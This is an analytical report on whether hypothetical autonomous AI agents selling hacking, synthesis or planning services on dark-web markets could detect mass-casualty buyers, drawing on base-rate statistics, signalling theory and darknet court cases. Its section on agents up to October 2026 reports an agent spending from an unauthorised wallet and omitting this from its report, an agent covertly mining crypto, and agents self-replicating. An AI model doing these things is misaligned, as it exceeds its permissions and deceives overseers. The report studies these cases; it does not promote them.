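# Whether anonymous AI service sellers could identify mass-casualty customers

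## The sellers, the buyers and what identification would require

Criminals have sold drugs, stolen data, hacking tools and technical help to strangers online for well over a decade. Much of this trade takes place on the dark web, hidden sites reachable only with special software such as the Tor browser, and a growing part takes place on encrypted messaging platforms. Buyers and sellers know each other by alias, and buyers pay in cryptocurrency. *Beneath the Surface* (2024), a study by the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI) and its counter-terrorism office (UNOCT), traces the rise of cybercrime-as-a-service, in which criminals sell or rent tools, access, hosting and skills to other offenders, who need money but very little skill of their own.

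People run these businesses today, but AI agents, programs built around a language model that can act on a computer over many steps, might one day run some of them. An AI seller is an autonomous AI agent, under no person's control, that sells services for money through anonymous channels. Such sellers are hypothetical, but if they existed, some of their buyers might be mass-casualty customers, who intend to use what they buy to kill many people or to build a weapon that could. Far more would be ordinary criminal buyers, whose purpose is profit or a limited crime such as fraud, theft or drug dealing. Whether an AI seller could distinguish the two groups depends on what passes between buyer and seller.

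### A model transaction

The AI seller advertises its services under an alias on a dark-web forum or in a messaging channel, and a buyer, also under an alias, writes to it over an encrypted connection. The buyer describes the job, the two agree on scope, price and deadline, and the seller asks for whatever information it needs to do the work. The buyer then pays cryptocurrency into escrow, where a third party, usually the marketplace, holds it until the job is done. The seller delivers, the buyer confirms that the result is usable, and the third party releases the payment, all without anyone meeting, speaking or showing an identity document.

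The seller has the buyer's request and follow-up questions, and can see the buyer's language, vocabulary, mistakes and the times messages arrive. The seller also has the amount and timing of the payment, some of the money's earlier movements if the currency keeps a public ledger, and the account's history on that market, such as its age, past orders and ratings. The seller does not have the buyer's legal name, location or employer, and cannot see the end use, meaning what the buyer finally does with the purchase. Payment fills none of these gaps. As Qu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a cryptocurrency wallet requires no verified identity, and whoever holds its cryptographic keys controls it. This also allows a program to hold money.

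The services are hacking, synthesis and planning. Hacking covers breaking into computers and selling access to them. Synthesis covers help with making a chemical or biological material, from written advice to placing an order with a laboratory that does the physical work. Planning covers research, schedules, budgets and logistics. The seller learns different things from each. A hacking order identifies a victim, and a synthesis order identifies a substance or something close to it. A planner can do little without knowing at least part of the goal. Hacking and planning can also be done entirely through messages and files, whereas an AI seller that deals in physical goods needs people to handle them. This is a smaller obstacle now that agents can hire people for physical tasks through RentaHuman, a platform Qu and colleagues mention.

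Six sorts of buyer could stand behind the alias.

| Buyer | What the buyer is after | What makes recognition hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary criminal buyer | Profit, or a limited crime | May order exactly what a mass-casualty customer would order |
| Terrorist group or supporter | Violence for a cause, but also funds, recruits and publicity | Many of its purchases have nothing to do with killing |
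| State weapons programme | A weapon, or a part or skill it lacks | Its orders can resemble industrial or research demand |
| Intermediary (a broker, front company or subcontractor) | A fee or a resale margin | May not know the end use, and the seller never meets the client |
| Undercover officer | Evidence against the seller or its customers | Plays whichever buyer the investigation calls for |
| Fantasist | Attention, or the feeling of taking part | Declares a murderous purpose without the means or the will to pursue it |

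A terrorist group is therefore not a mass-casualty customer in every purchase. UNICRI and UNOCT list recruitment, propaganda and fundraising among such groups' online activities, and a group that buys stolen card numbers to raise money is committing fraud and looks like any other fraudster. Governments have also never agreed on a definition of terrorism. The UN study instead uses a 2004 Security Council description based on the intent to kill, seriously injure or take hostages in order to spread terror or coerce a government, and a seller cannot observe that intent.

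The UN researchers also could not reliably establish who was behind a cyber-attack or why, even with commercial monitoring tools and help from police forces. They did find clear signs that people driven by a belief system, and not only by money, deal with cybercriminals on these markets. This evidence applies only partly to an AI seller. The researchers watched from outside and after the fact, while a seller talks to the buyer and can ask questions before doing any work. But the researchers say the material that would have helped them most includes storage media seized in investigations, which no anonymous seller has.

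Undercover officers and fantasists create the opposite problem, because they may claim a mass-casualty purpose they do not have. Turning either away is a false refusal, meaning the seller has rejected a buyer who is not a mass-casualty customer. Refusing an officer also keeps the seller out of a sting.

### Four meanings of "identify"

Identifying a buyer can mean knowing who the buyer is (a name, a person or an organisation), what kind of buyer it is (in the sense of the table above), or what the end use is. It can also mean having enough suspicion to refuse, which doesn't require a settled belief about any of these.

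Buyers with different aims might place the same order. Suppose a buyer wants access to the office email of a freight company that carries industrial chemicals among many other goods. An ordinary criminal could use it for forged invoices, cargo theft or extortion, but somebody planning mass harm might have another use for it.

Suppose the buyer once used the same alias on an open forum, and the seller uses it to identify him as a man with two convictions for fraud. If he is an intermediary, knowing his identity would mislead the seller, because his record suggests theft but the end use is up to a client he may never have questioned.

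Suppose the seller finds no name, but the messages are full of an armed group's slogans. The seller then has a fair idea of the kind of buyer, but still cannot tell whether the group wants money from forged invoices or something from the cargo.

A buyer might also write that the aim is to kill people. If the seller takes this at face value, they learn the end use but not the buyer's name, or whether the buyer is a group, a state or a lone attacker. The statement may not be true, however, since a fantasist or an undercover officer could have written it.

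Finally, suppose the buyer gives no reason, shows no interest in invoices or bank details, and asks only about the chemical loads. The seller does not know the buyer's name, what kind of buyer it is, or the end use, but may still have enough information to refuse.

A seller only has to decide whether to serve a customer, while a prosecutor needs the customer's name and an export-control official needs to know the end use. Suspicion is therefore the weakest form of identification that could still stop a seller from serving a mass-casualty customer. It is also the easiest to overdo, since a seller that refuses on the slightest suspicion will soon refuse nearly everyone.

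### Why recognition matters

The question arises from the argument that self-interested AI sellers would turn down mass-casualty work even if they had no moral objection to it. An AI seller depends on paying customers and on data centres, electricity, networks and payment systems that people maintain. A mass-casualty attack could damage these directly, or provoke governments into a crackdown that shuts the seller down. According to the argument, a seller that wants to keep operating would therefore lose more from such an attack than any fee could make up for.

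Whether AI sellers would have this motive is one matter. What the motive could achieve is another, and a little arithmetic helps with it. Let F be the fee for an order, L the loss that the seller would suffer from an attack its work made possible, and p the probability, as far as the seller can judge, that this order leads to such an attack. On the argument's own terms, the seller should refuse when

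p × L > F.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is a million times F. The seller should then refuse any order for which p is above one in a million. But if it cannot tell orders apart, it has to assign them all the same p, which depends on the base rate, the share of all orders that come from mass-casualty customers. If p is one in ten million, the seller serves everybody, including mass-casualty customers, and if p is one in a hundred thousand, it refuses everybody.

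A stronger motive makes L larger and so lowers the threshold for refusal, but it doesn't help the seller choose between buyers. Selective restraint requires p to differ between orders in a way the seller can detect.

### What AI agents had done by October 2026

No public record up to late October 2026 shows an AI agent that is accountable to no one and sells hacking, synthesis or planning help to strangers. The known cases match only part of that description. Some agents earn a little money with human backing, some took resources without permission, and some copied themselves in tests.

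Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it works without real-time human oversight, acquires and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and adapts as conditions change. Its expected revenue must at least cover the costs of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Writing in April 2026, they acknowledged that this financial condition was hard to meet, and that the difficulty helped explain why no fully self-sovereign agent existed. They cited a 2025 benchmark of freelance jobs on which even leading agents completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved since, and Qu and colleagues add that an agent could be profitable in one narrow line of work without being good at everything.

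The largest visible experiment in paid agents is iLands, a commercial platform that opened in July 2026. According to PawLogic's launch statement, *iLands launches* (2026), agents there keep their earnings, may turn down jobs, subcontract tasks to one another and go dormant when their balance runs out. The platform's home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, reported 77,508 active agents on 23 October and features a few sales, including a $100 licence for a two-song series.

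People set these agents up and the company pays part of the bill, so they are not AI sellers. The journalist Smith (2026) reproduced a post in which the founder, Kaixin Tang, said that new agents start with the equivalent of $3 to $10 and spend about 23 cents a day, and that the company covers much of the cost. At that rate, a starting balance lasts roughly two to six weeks even if the agent sells nothing. Tang's count of 173 dormant agents among more than 27,000 is therefore weak evidence that the rest were earning. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes unsolicited offers to journalists and academics, including a fact-check for $20, and many messages from agents reporting that they made no money.

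Direct tests also support this. For *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a working iPhone app, a computer, $350 and the instruction to grow the business. After 24 hours the agent had $250.50, five more users and no new revenue. This was a single run in a lawful trade, where the agent had to find customers for a minor product. A seller of scarce criminal services might find buyers more easily.

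A software developer on X made a less secure claim, which the Korean outlet OhmyNews reported in *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*. He told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. He says one of them opened a cryptocurrency wallet, sent about 40 subordinate agents into online contests and won about $5 in 30 hours. The story rests on his word. He had also connected the model to his own software, which he designed to let agents schedule their work and rewrite their code.

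Better-documented cases concern agents that took resources without permission. The experimental agent ROME had not set up a business, but Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a team affiliated with Alibaba caught it trying to mine cryptocurrency during training, without any instruction to do so. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* adds that the researchers attributed this to a side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

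The second case bears more closely on refusal. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that an internal OpenAI model, asked to test a trading app, paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were practically worthless. According to the logs, the model considered whether it was allowed to spend them and decided that their lack of cash value made it acceptable. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out three months later. So an agent looking for funds has already weighed the harm of an act on its own, but it concluded that it could go ahead. The self-interest argument requires that such a judgement lead the agent to refuse.

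On staying in operation, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) shows agents copying themselves in tests. It distinguishes the danger of a person releasing such an agent on purpose from that of an agent copying itself on its own initiative. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) goes further on the financial side, with software agents that rent their own servers. Its tests used replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, and a person starts the first agent.

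Anthropic estimated on 12 October that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic also stressed that it had not shown a fully autonomous system doing this on real devices, Gulf News reported in *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. In the first round of a British government test, earlier models struggled with the identity checks that cloud companies require of new customers, according to Playtech.ro's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*.

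The difference between self-directed and uncontrolled agents matters most in crime. An attack tool that Symantec caught this summer could take up to 100,000 actions without approval, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that it had human operators, as do the criminal chatbots now on sale. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent built to maximise revenue could drift into illegal work if that work pays better. This forecast is reasonable, but nobody has yet documented an agent entering a criminal market of its own accord.

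Scenarios have gone much further than real events. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a speculative forecast, has about 100,000 AIs running beyond human control by November 2026. Some 70% of them exist to earn money, and a dark-web marketplace hires them out as freelancers. About 3% have destructive goals, and these make contact with terrorist groups. The percentages are the author's guesses, not evidence. The division is still useful because the identification problem applies to the money-earning AIs. They could serve a mass-casualty customer without knowing it, whereas an AI that seeks out terrorists has no need to recognise them.

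## What one anonymous order can reveal

An AI seller that wants to avoid mass-casualty customers has to judge a single order from a stranger. The order might contain a warning sign, such as an odd question or an unusual target. The sign's value depends on how much more often mass-casualty customers show it than other buyers do, and on how common mass-casualty customers are.

### Bayes' rule with a rare customer

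Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these two quantities. It is simplest when written in odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the sign appears among mass-casualty customers as among other buyers. If the sign appears equally often in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

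The figures in this example are illustrative because the market does not exist. Out of 100,000 orders, 5 come from mass-casualty customers, so the starting odds are about 1 to 20,000. The seller's check catches 90% of these orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 90. On average, the check flags 4.5 of the 5 orders from mass-casualty customers and about 1,000 of the others. Only about 0.45% of the roughly 1,004 flagged orders therefore come from mass-casualty customers.

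For a flagged order to have an even chance of coming from a mass-casualty customer, the likelihood ratio would have to be near 20,000. A check that caught 90% of these customers could wrongly flag no more than about one in 22,000 other buyers.

The check in the example is right about 99% of all orders, but a check that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.995% of them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that a model can reach 99% accuracy without detecting a single true case. Test results can also mislead when harmful cases are more common in the test than in real use. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service that screens text for harm, used test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, so it recalculated how many flags would be correct if only 1%, 5% or 10% of texts were harmful.

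*PhreshPhish* (2025) shows how steep the decline can be in detecting phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. It tested four detectors on collections in which the share of phishing sites ranged from 5% down to 0.05%, and every detector performed worse as phishing became rarer. The base rate in the example above is a tenth of the lowest rate in that test.

Developers of phishing detectors also have thousands of confirmed cases to learn from, while an AI seller would have almost none. The seller could estimate its rate of false alarms well enough, because nearly all its buyers are ordinary. Its catch rate would be harder to estimate, because mass-casualty customers are few and don't report back. Suppose the seller learned of five past cases and found that its check had flagged all five. The true catch rate could still be as low as 57%, according to the Wilson interval,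 the method *SITO* uses for its margins of error.

### Adding more checks

A seller could run several checks and flag only buyers who fail all of them. If the checks are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The table continues the example, assuming each check is as good as the original one.

| Checks a buyer must fail | Combined likelihood ratio | Mass-casualty customers flagged, out of 5 | Other buyers flagged | Share of flags that are real |
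|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| Two | 8,100 | 4.05 | 10 | 29% |
| Three | 729,000 | 3.65 | 0.1 | 97% |

With three checks, the seller is nearly certain about the buyers it flags, but it misses an average of 1.35 of the 5 mass-casualty customers, up from 0.5 with a single check.

Two checks are independent only if failing one does not make failing the other any more likely, both among ordinary buyers and among mass-casualty customers. Real checks rarely meet this condition because they draw on the same few messages. Suppose one check looks for technical vocabulary and another for an unusual interest in toxic materials. A chemistry student would probably fail both for the same innocent reason, while an attacker who has thought about what looks suspicious would probably pass both.

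Using both checks helps much less if they wrongly flag many of the same buyers. If half of the ordinary buyers who fail the vocabulary check also fail the other one, about 500 false flags remain instead of 10. The share of flags that are real rises from 0.45% to only 0.8%, rather than to 29%.

Combining detectors can increase false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) merged several detectors of AI-generated images and found that the combination raised false alarms 9.4 times as often as one of the detectors used alone. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's. The study tested images rather than buyers, but it shows that a seller cannot assume that adding a check will improve its screening.

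### The experience of counter-terrorism

Governments have faced this problem with far more data than an anonymous seller would have. In a hypothetical example from the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, quoted in The Intercept (2017), police across the West apply a profile to 25 million Muslims to find the 22 who will become terrorists that year. The profile catches all 22 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so the police also jail 250,000 innocent people.

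Sageman's profile has a likelihood ratio of 100, slightly better than the seller's check, but it does worse because the people it is meant to identify are much rarer. *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021) puts the rate in Western countries at about 3 new "global neojihadis", his term for terrorists of the al-Qaeda type, per 100 million people a year. The example's rate of 5 in 100,000 is more than 1,600 times higher. A higher rate is plausible for a criminal market, since its customers are not a random sample of the public, but 5 in 100,000 is a guess and the true rate could be much lower.

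Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, surveyed the literature on algorithms claimed to predict attacks and found both practical and statistical problems. A 2008 US National Research Council report called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", according to Tunkelang's *NRC Report*. Tunkelang added that any such technique produces false positives and should be compared with the alternatives.

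One alternative is to begin with a suspect. Jonas and Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies needed to be able to quickly find and combine information about specific people. This advice is of little use to an AI seller, which has no list of suspects and doesn't know its buyers' names.

The most encouraging study, *Identifying Terrorists using Banking Data* (Levitt, 2012), found several variables in a large British bank's records that correlated strongly with terrorism-related activity. Among the strongest was having both an Islamic given name and an Islamic surname. A seller who knows only an alias cannot use that variable, and a great many innocent people have such names.

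Taipale (2007) did not accept the pessimistic view, telling the US Senate's judiciary committee that many critics of data mining had misunderstood it. One reasonable defence is that a flag can prompt an inquiry rather than decide its outcome. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, uses flags this way. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags an account, trained staff read the surrounding conversation, and a few cases are investigated further. The company says staff review is necessary because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent.

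The strongest reason not to apply the counter-terrorism results directly is that they concern false alarms with very serious consequences. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security writer Schneier compared hunting for terrorist plots with detecting credit-card fraud, where a false alarm means the bank has to phone the cardholder. Fraud is also much more common and follows clearer patterns. An AI seller looks for something as rare as a terrorist plot, but its false alarms do about as little harm as the bank's.

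### When refusal pays

Let m be the seller's profit on an ordinary order, L the average loss from serving a mass-casualty customer, and p the probability that the order comes from such a customer. If the seller serves the buyer, it can expect to gain (1 − p) × m − p × L. If it refuses, it gains nothing. Refusal therefore pays when

p > m / (m + L).

This is close to the previous section's rule, p × L > F, but p now refers to the buyer instead of the attack. L is therefore an average over all mass-casualty customers, including those whose plans fail or are abandoned.

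Suppose m is $1,000 and L is $10 million, which puts the threshold at about 0.01%. An unexamined order has a probability of 0.005%, half the threshold, so a seller without any check serves everybody. With the single check from the example, a flagged order has a probability of 0.45%, which is 45 times the threshold, so the seller refuses it. The probability for an unflagged order is about 0.0005%, a twentieth of the threshold, so the seller serves it.

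The seller therefore refuses about 1,004 buyers without believing that any particular one is a mass-casualty customer. The roughly 1,000 false refusals cost it $1 million in profit, but refusing these buyers reduces its expected loss from mass-casualty customers from $50 million to $5 million.

At these stakes, the seller would also do better to refuse anyone who fails either of two independent checks than to wait until it is nearly certain about a buyer. Refusing only buyers who fail both checks would save $990,000 in profit on ordinary orders compared with a single check, but add $4.5 million to the expected losses. Refusing anyone who fails either check would turn away nearly 2,000 ordinary buyers and let through, on average, only 0.05 of the 5 mass-casualty customers.

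These results depend on L, which the seller would have to guess. If L is below about $222,000, even flagged orders are worth serving. If L is above about $198 million, even unflagged orders are too risky, and the seller must close or find a better check. The larger the loss, the better the check must be for the seller to stay in business. The previous section used a loss of a million times the fee, which falls in this upper range and would require a check that caught about 98% of mass-casualty customers.

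The base rate matters just as much. If one order in a million came from a mass-casualty customer, a flagged order would have only a 0.009% chance of coming from one. That is just under the threshold, so the seller would serve everyone, including the customers it flagged.

The same evidence can be enough to refuse a customer but not enough to justify a stronger step, such as calling the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* recounts that about a dozen employees read the messages and disagreed about whether the threat was real. The company banned the account but did not call the police because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. In February 2026, the account's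 owner, an 18-year-old, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

The reasons for the decision are in dispute. Lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI has since said that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The figure therefore doesn't measure how many flags were correct or how many dangerous users the company missed.

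OpenAI had several days of conversation to judge from, but its ban did not prevent the shooting. An AI seller judging one order would usually have less material. It would only have to decide whether to serve the buyer, not whether to contact police, and a refused buyer could try another seller.

A low threshold also doesn't guarantee that the seller refuses the right people. Suppose mass-casualty customers learn to avoid the check, so that it catches 10% of them instead of 90%. A flagged order still has a 0.05% chance of coming from one of them, five times the threshold, so the seller still refuses flagged buyers. But it now serves, on average, 4.5 of the 5 mass-casualty customers.

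### Hacking, synthesis and planning compared

A request can be a sign that the buyer is a mass-casualty customer, and the sign is stronger when fewer ordinary buyers want the same thing. The next table uses the same 100,000 orders and assumes, again for illustration, that one of the 5 mass-casualty customers makes each kind of request.

| Request | Orders from other buyers | Likelihood ratio | Share from mass-casualty customers |
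|---|---|---|---|
| An intrusion tool | 20,000 | 1 | 0.005% |
| A plan involving one busy public building | 200 | 100 | 0.5% |
| An unusual biological or chemical request | 10 | 2,000 | 9% |

Under the $10 million assumption, the seller would serve the first buyer and refuse the other two.

The hacking row reflects wide demand for hacking help among people who want money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cyber actor and an organised scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make their existing work more efficient. It also mentions a group of accounts that sought help with phishing. The report does not measure this demand, but it supports the general point that many kinds of criminal business could request an intrusion tool. A seller would therefore learn more from the buyer's choice of target than from the tool requested.

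Planning orders vary more in how much they reveal. Almost anyone might order a schedule, a budget or travel arrangements. A request about one building narrows the range of likely buyers, though it could still come from a burglar, a protester or an event organiser. The buyer also has to tell the planner at least part of the goal.

Synthesis orders differ widely in how much they reveal. Many buyers on a criminal market want help with drugs, so a request that fits drug production reveals little. But some biological and chemical requests have no obvious use in fraud, theft or drug dealing, so few ordinary criminals would make them. A state weapons programme might still avoid revealing itself this way if what it needs also has industrial uses.

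Requests to chatbots give some idea of who else asks such questions. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into users who asked how to make these weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons, which a person may want for a single victim. The Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* describes a user who asked how to prepare a poison and then mentioned killing their parents. Those killings would be murder, but they would not make the user a mass-casualty customer.

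Legitimate researchers ask related questions too. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI's executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because that would block people working in health. Such people would be much rarer among an AI seller's customers, since a researcher with lawful suppliers and colleagues has little reason to pay a stranger on the dark web. The same request should therefore raise more suspicion there than on a public chatbot. It would still not be proof, because the 9% in the table means that ten of every eleven such buyers have some other purpose.

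### What buyers say about their purpose

If the seller asks what the purchase is for, a mass-casualty customer who wants to be served will say it is for making money, as an ordinary criminal would.

Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. Speakers give up nothing by saying it and aren't bound by it, and listeners can't verify it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) examines when such talk can still convey private information. It works best when speaker and listener want similar outcomes. For example, someone arranging to meet a friend has no reason to lie about the place.

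A buyer and a wary seller do not have this shared interest. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the speaker wants the listener to take the same action whatever the truth is, talk is uninformative in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Buyers always want the seller to accept the order. If the words "this is for fraud" got orders accepted, everyone would use them, and the seller would learn to ignore them. In Bayes' rule, the statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

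This outcome is a pooling equilibrium, in which different kinds of buyer behave alike. The opposite is a separating equilibrium, in which each kind behaves differently and so reveals itself. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of this branch of economics, covers separation as well as cheap talk. To separate buyers, the seller needs a signal that is worth sending for ordinary buyers but not for mass-casualty customers. A mass-casualty customer will copy an ordinary buyer whenever the cost of doing so, c, is less than the value of the service to that customer, v.

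A customer can lie about an order's purpose with almost no effort or expense. Raising the price of entry may not help much, because someone set on mass killing could value the service very highly. A state weapons programme could pay a high deposit more easily than a small-time fraudster. Asking for proof of identity would not separate the groups either, because ordinary criminals also have reasons to stay anonymous.

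A buyer can fake a stated purpose more easily than the need for a particular product. Take the order for access to a freight company's email from the previous section. If the buyer claims to be planning invoice fraud, the seller could offer access to the accounts department only. A fraudster loses little by accepting. Somebody interested in the chemical loads must either accept access that is useless to them or press for more, so pressing for more helps the seller tell the two apart. The method fails if the buyer can get the missing access through a separate, innocent-looking order.

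It also fails when an ordinary buyer wants the wider access. A cargo thief needs to know about the loads too, so the seller would refuse some thieves along with the occasional attacker.

A careful customer would never openly declare a murderous purpose. Most such declarations may come from undercover officers, who have posed as buyers on darknet markets, or from jokers, fantasists and people testing the seller. Users have also asked the chatbots Claude, Gemini and Grok about biological weapons, and the Wall Street Journal could not tell whether those conversations were real attempts or tests of the systems' limits, according to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*.

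Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 buyers announce that they intend to kill many people, and that one of them means it. Each announcement has a 5% chance of being sincere, so each is probably false. The seller would still refuse all 20, because 5% is 500 times the threshold. But the other four mass-casualty customers have announced nothing, so the seller cannot distinguish them this way from the remaining buyers.

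## What darknet sellers of weapons and poisons knew about their buyers

Human sellers have judged anonymous buyers for years, and a few have supplied people who killed or said they meant to. Court records from Germany and the United States show what two of these sellers, a pistol dealer and a poison dealer, knew when they agreed to sell. Only the poison dealer's customer revealed her plan. Sellers cannot rely on the market to exclude dangerous customers, because market rules mostly concern goods and sellers.

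### What market rules cover

A darknet market looks much like an ordinary shopping site. Deutscher Bundestag's *BT-Drs. 19/9508* (2019), a bill before the German parliament, mentions thumbnails, advertising, seller ratings and suggestions for further purchases. The operator has to stop strangers from cheating one another without help from the courts. Escrow protects buyers from sellers who take the money and disappear, and buyers use ratings to warn others. Fees discourage throwaway accounts, and bans keep some goods off the site.

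*Toad in the Hole or Mapo Tofu?*, by Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, compared three English-language and two Chinese-language markets over seven weeks in July and August 2021. The researchers' program collected pages once a week and gathered data on 384 vendors in the English markets and 4,429 in the Chinese ones. These numbers do not reflect the markets' sizes, because the two largest English markets restricted automated visits so tightly that the researchers could record only 20 to 25 leading vendors a week on each. The English sample covers less than a tenth of the roughly 5,300 vendor accounts on the three markets and favours the most successful vendors. These sampling limits matter less for the markets' rules, which the researchers could read directly.

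| Market | Language | Bans that bear on violence | What a buyer needs to open an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark0de Reborn | English | Anything related to terrorism | Username and password |
| White House Market | English | Weapons, murder for hire, anything related to terrorism | Username and password |
| Cartel Marketplace | English | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, murder for hire | Username and password |
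| Chinese Exchange Market | Chinese | None | Password and a small subscription in bitcoin |
| Tea Horse Road | Chinese | "Unethical resources" and material for subverting the state | Username, two passwords and $10 in bitcoin |

The bans apply to listings. Dark0de Reborn's rule on terrorism comes closest to restricting what buyers do with their purchases, but an ordinary listing for a pistol shows no connection to terrorism, whatever the buyer intends. The Chinese Exchange Market prohibited nothing, and one Chinese vendor whom Wang and colleagues followed offered to hurt people for money.

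The other rules are for assessing sellers. Cartel Marketplace gave each seller a trust level based on sales, reviews, disputes and time on the site, and Dark0de Reborn let sellers bring their scores from other markets. White House Market offered lower fees to sellers who had their products tested regularly. Buyers had to solve a puzzle to prove they were human, but none of the rules Wang and colleagues describe required them to give a name or a reason for buying.

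Some market rules discouraged sellers from finding out more about their buyers. Cartel Marketplace did not tolerate searches for identifying information. Dark0de Reborn told users to avoid long message exchanges unless they paid for them through the market. A seller who questioned every customer or looked into their past would have gone against one of these rules.

The bans lend some support to the idea that self-interested sellers would hold back. Operators who profited from drugs and fraud still refused certain kinds of trade, perhaps from moral distaste or to avoid police attention. But they based the bans on the product, which they could check by reading the listing. An AI seller could easily copy such a rule, which would exclude mass-casualty customers who ask for something banned but not those who order what ordinary criminals also order.

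### Counting weapons on sale

Broadhurst, Foye and colleagues (2021), in *Illicit firearms and other weapons on the darknet markets*, searched 8 general and 12 specialist markets between July and December 2019. They found 2,124 weapons and 215 vendors, 18 of whom were active on more than one market. Firearms made up about 84% of the total, mostly handguns. The rest included ammunition, explosives, pepper spray, knives and 112 digital products, most of them manuals. Twelve items, or about 0.6%, were classed as chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

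Many of these offers may never have led to a sale. In *Characterising the online weapons trafficking on cryptomarkets*, Rhumorbarbe, Werner and colleagues examined 386 weapons listings on nine markets in February 2016 and found buyer feedback on only 10. Because markets encourage customers to leave reviews, the researchers concluded that few weapons had been sold. They also noted that fraud is common in this trade and that sellers can forge reviews. The 12 items in the later survey may therefore include some that never existed. The larger total for 2019 does not show that the trade grew, because the two surveys covered different markets and counted different things.

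Neither survey observed the buyers, so neither provides the base rate that an AI seller would need. In the 2016 survey, 39 of the 98 firearms listings were labelled "custom", which vendors use for a listing created at a particular buyer's request. In such sales the seller has usually exchanged messages with the buyer beforehand, and so has more to judge from than a click on an advertisement. Another 22 custom listings did not indicate what was for sale, and a market cannot enforce a ban on goods that a listing does not describe.

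### The Munich pistol

On 22 July 2016, an 18-year-old named David S. shot and killed nine people at a Munich shopping centre and then killed himself. He had bought his pistol from Philipp K., who sold guns as "Rico" on the German darknet forum Deutschland im Deep Web. Legal scholar Wagner's *Strafbarkeit wegen fahrlässiger Tötung und fahrlässiger Körperverletzung durch illegalen Verkauf von Waffen* sets out what the Munich regional court established about the sale. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case summary, *LG München I, Urteil vom 19.01.2018, 12 KLs 111 Js 239798/16*, adds some details of the seller's business.

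Philipp K. entered this scene in 2012 as a collector. By early 2016 he was unemployed and had decided to sell guns for a living. He bought the pistol for €1,600 and sold it with about 200 rounds of ammunition for €4,000.

David S. had joined the forum in 2015 and had tried and failed several times to buy a pistol of this make. He and Philipp K. negotiated through encrypted messages and then met at the bus station in Marburg on 20 May 2016. David S. wore a long black leather coat despite the warm weather and seemed nervous. He said he wanted something he could start shooting with straight away. Philipp K. did not ask what the gun was for, but David S. volunteered that he was moving to an unsafe area and needed protection. He also complained, using a slur for foreigners, that someone had scratched his car.

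David S. soon asked for more ammunition, and he and Philipp K. met again on 18 July. This time David S. was smartly dressed and much more relaxed. He said he wanted to fire the rounds with friends on holiday and, if any were left over, perhaps shoot a few foreigners, but he took the remark back at once. Philipp K. asked him several times whether he was sure he wouldn't do anything stupid, and David S. repeatedly assured him that he had not meant it. Philipp K. then sold him about 350 more rounds for €350, four days before the attack.

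Philipp K. therefore noticed the most important sign and asked about it, but he accepted an answer that a joker and a killer would both have given. The €350 was also very little for the risk. Under the first section's rule, a seller who valued his freedom at €1 million should have refused if the chance of an attack was above about one in 2,900.

By then, however, refusing to sell might not have saved anyone. David S. used 147 rounds for practice and fired 59 in the attack, a total of 206. The first sale had included between 200 and 217 rounds, so, as Wagner points out, he may not have needed the second batch. The clearest warning came after he already had the gun. An AI seller could have the same problem with a repeat customer, since it would learn most about the buyer over several orders, and the first order might already have provided what the buyer needed.

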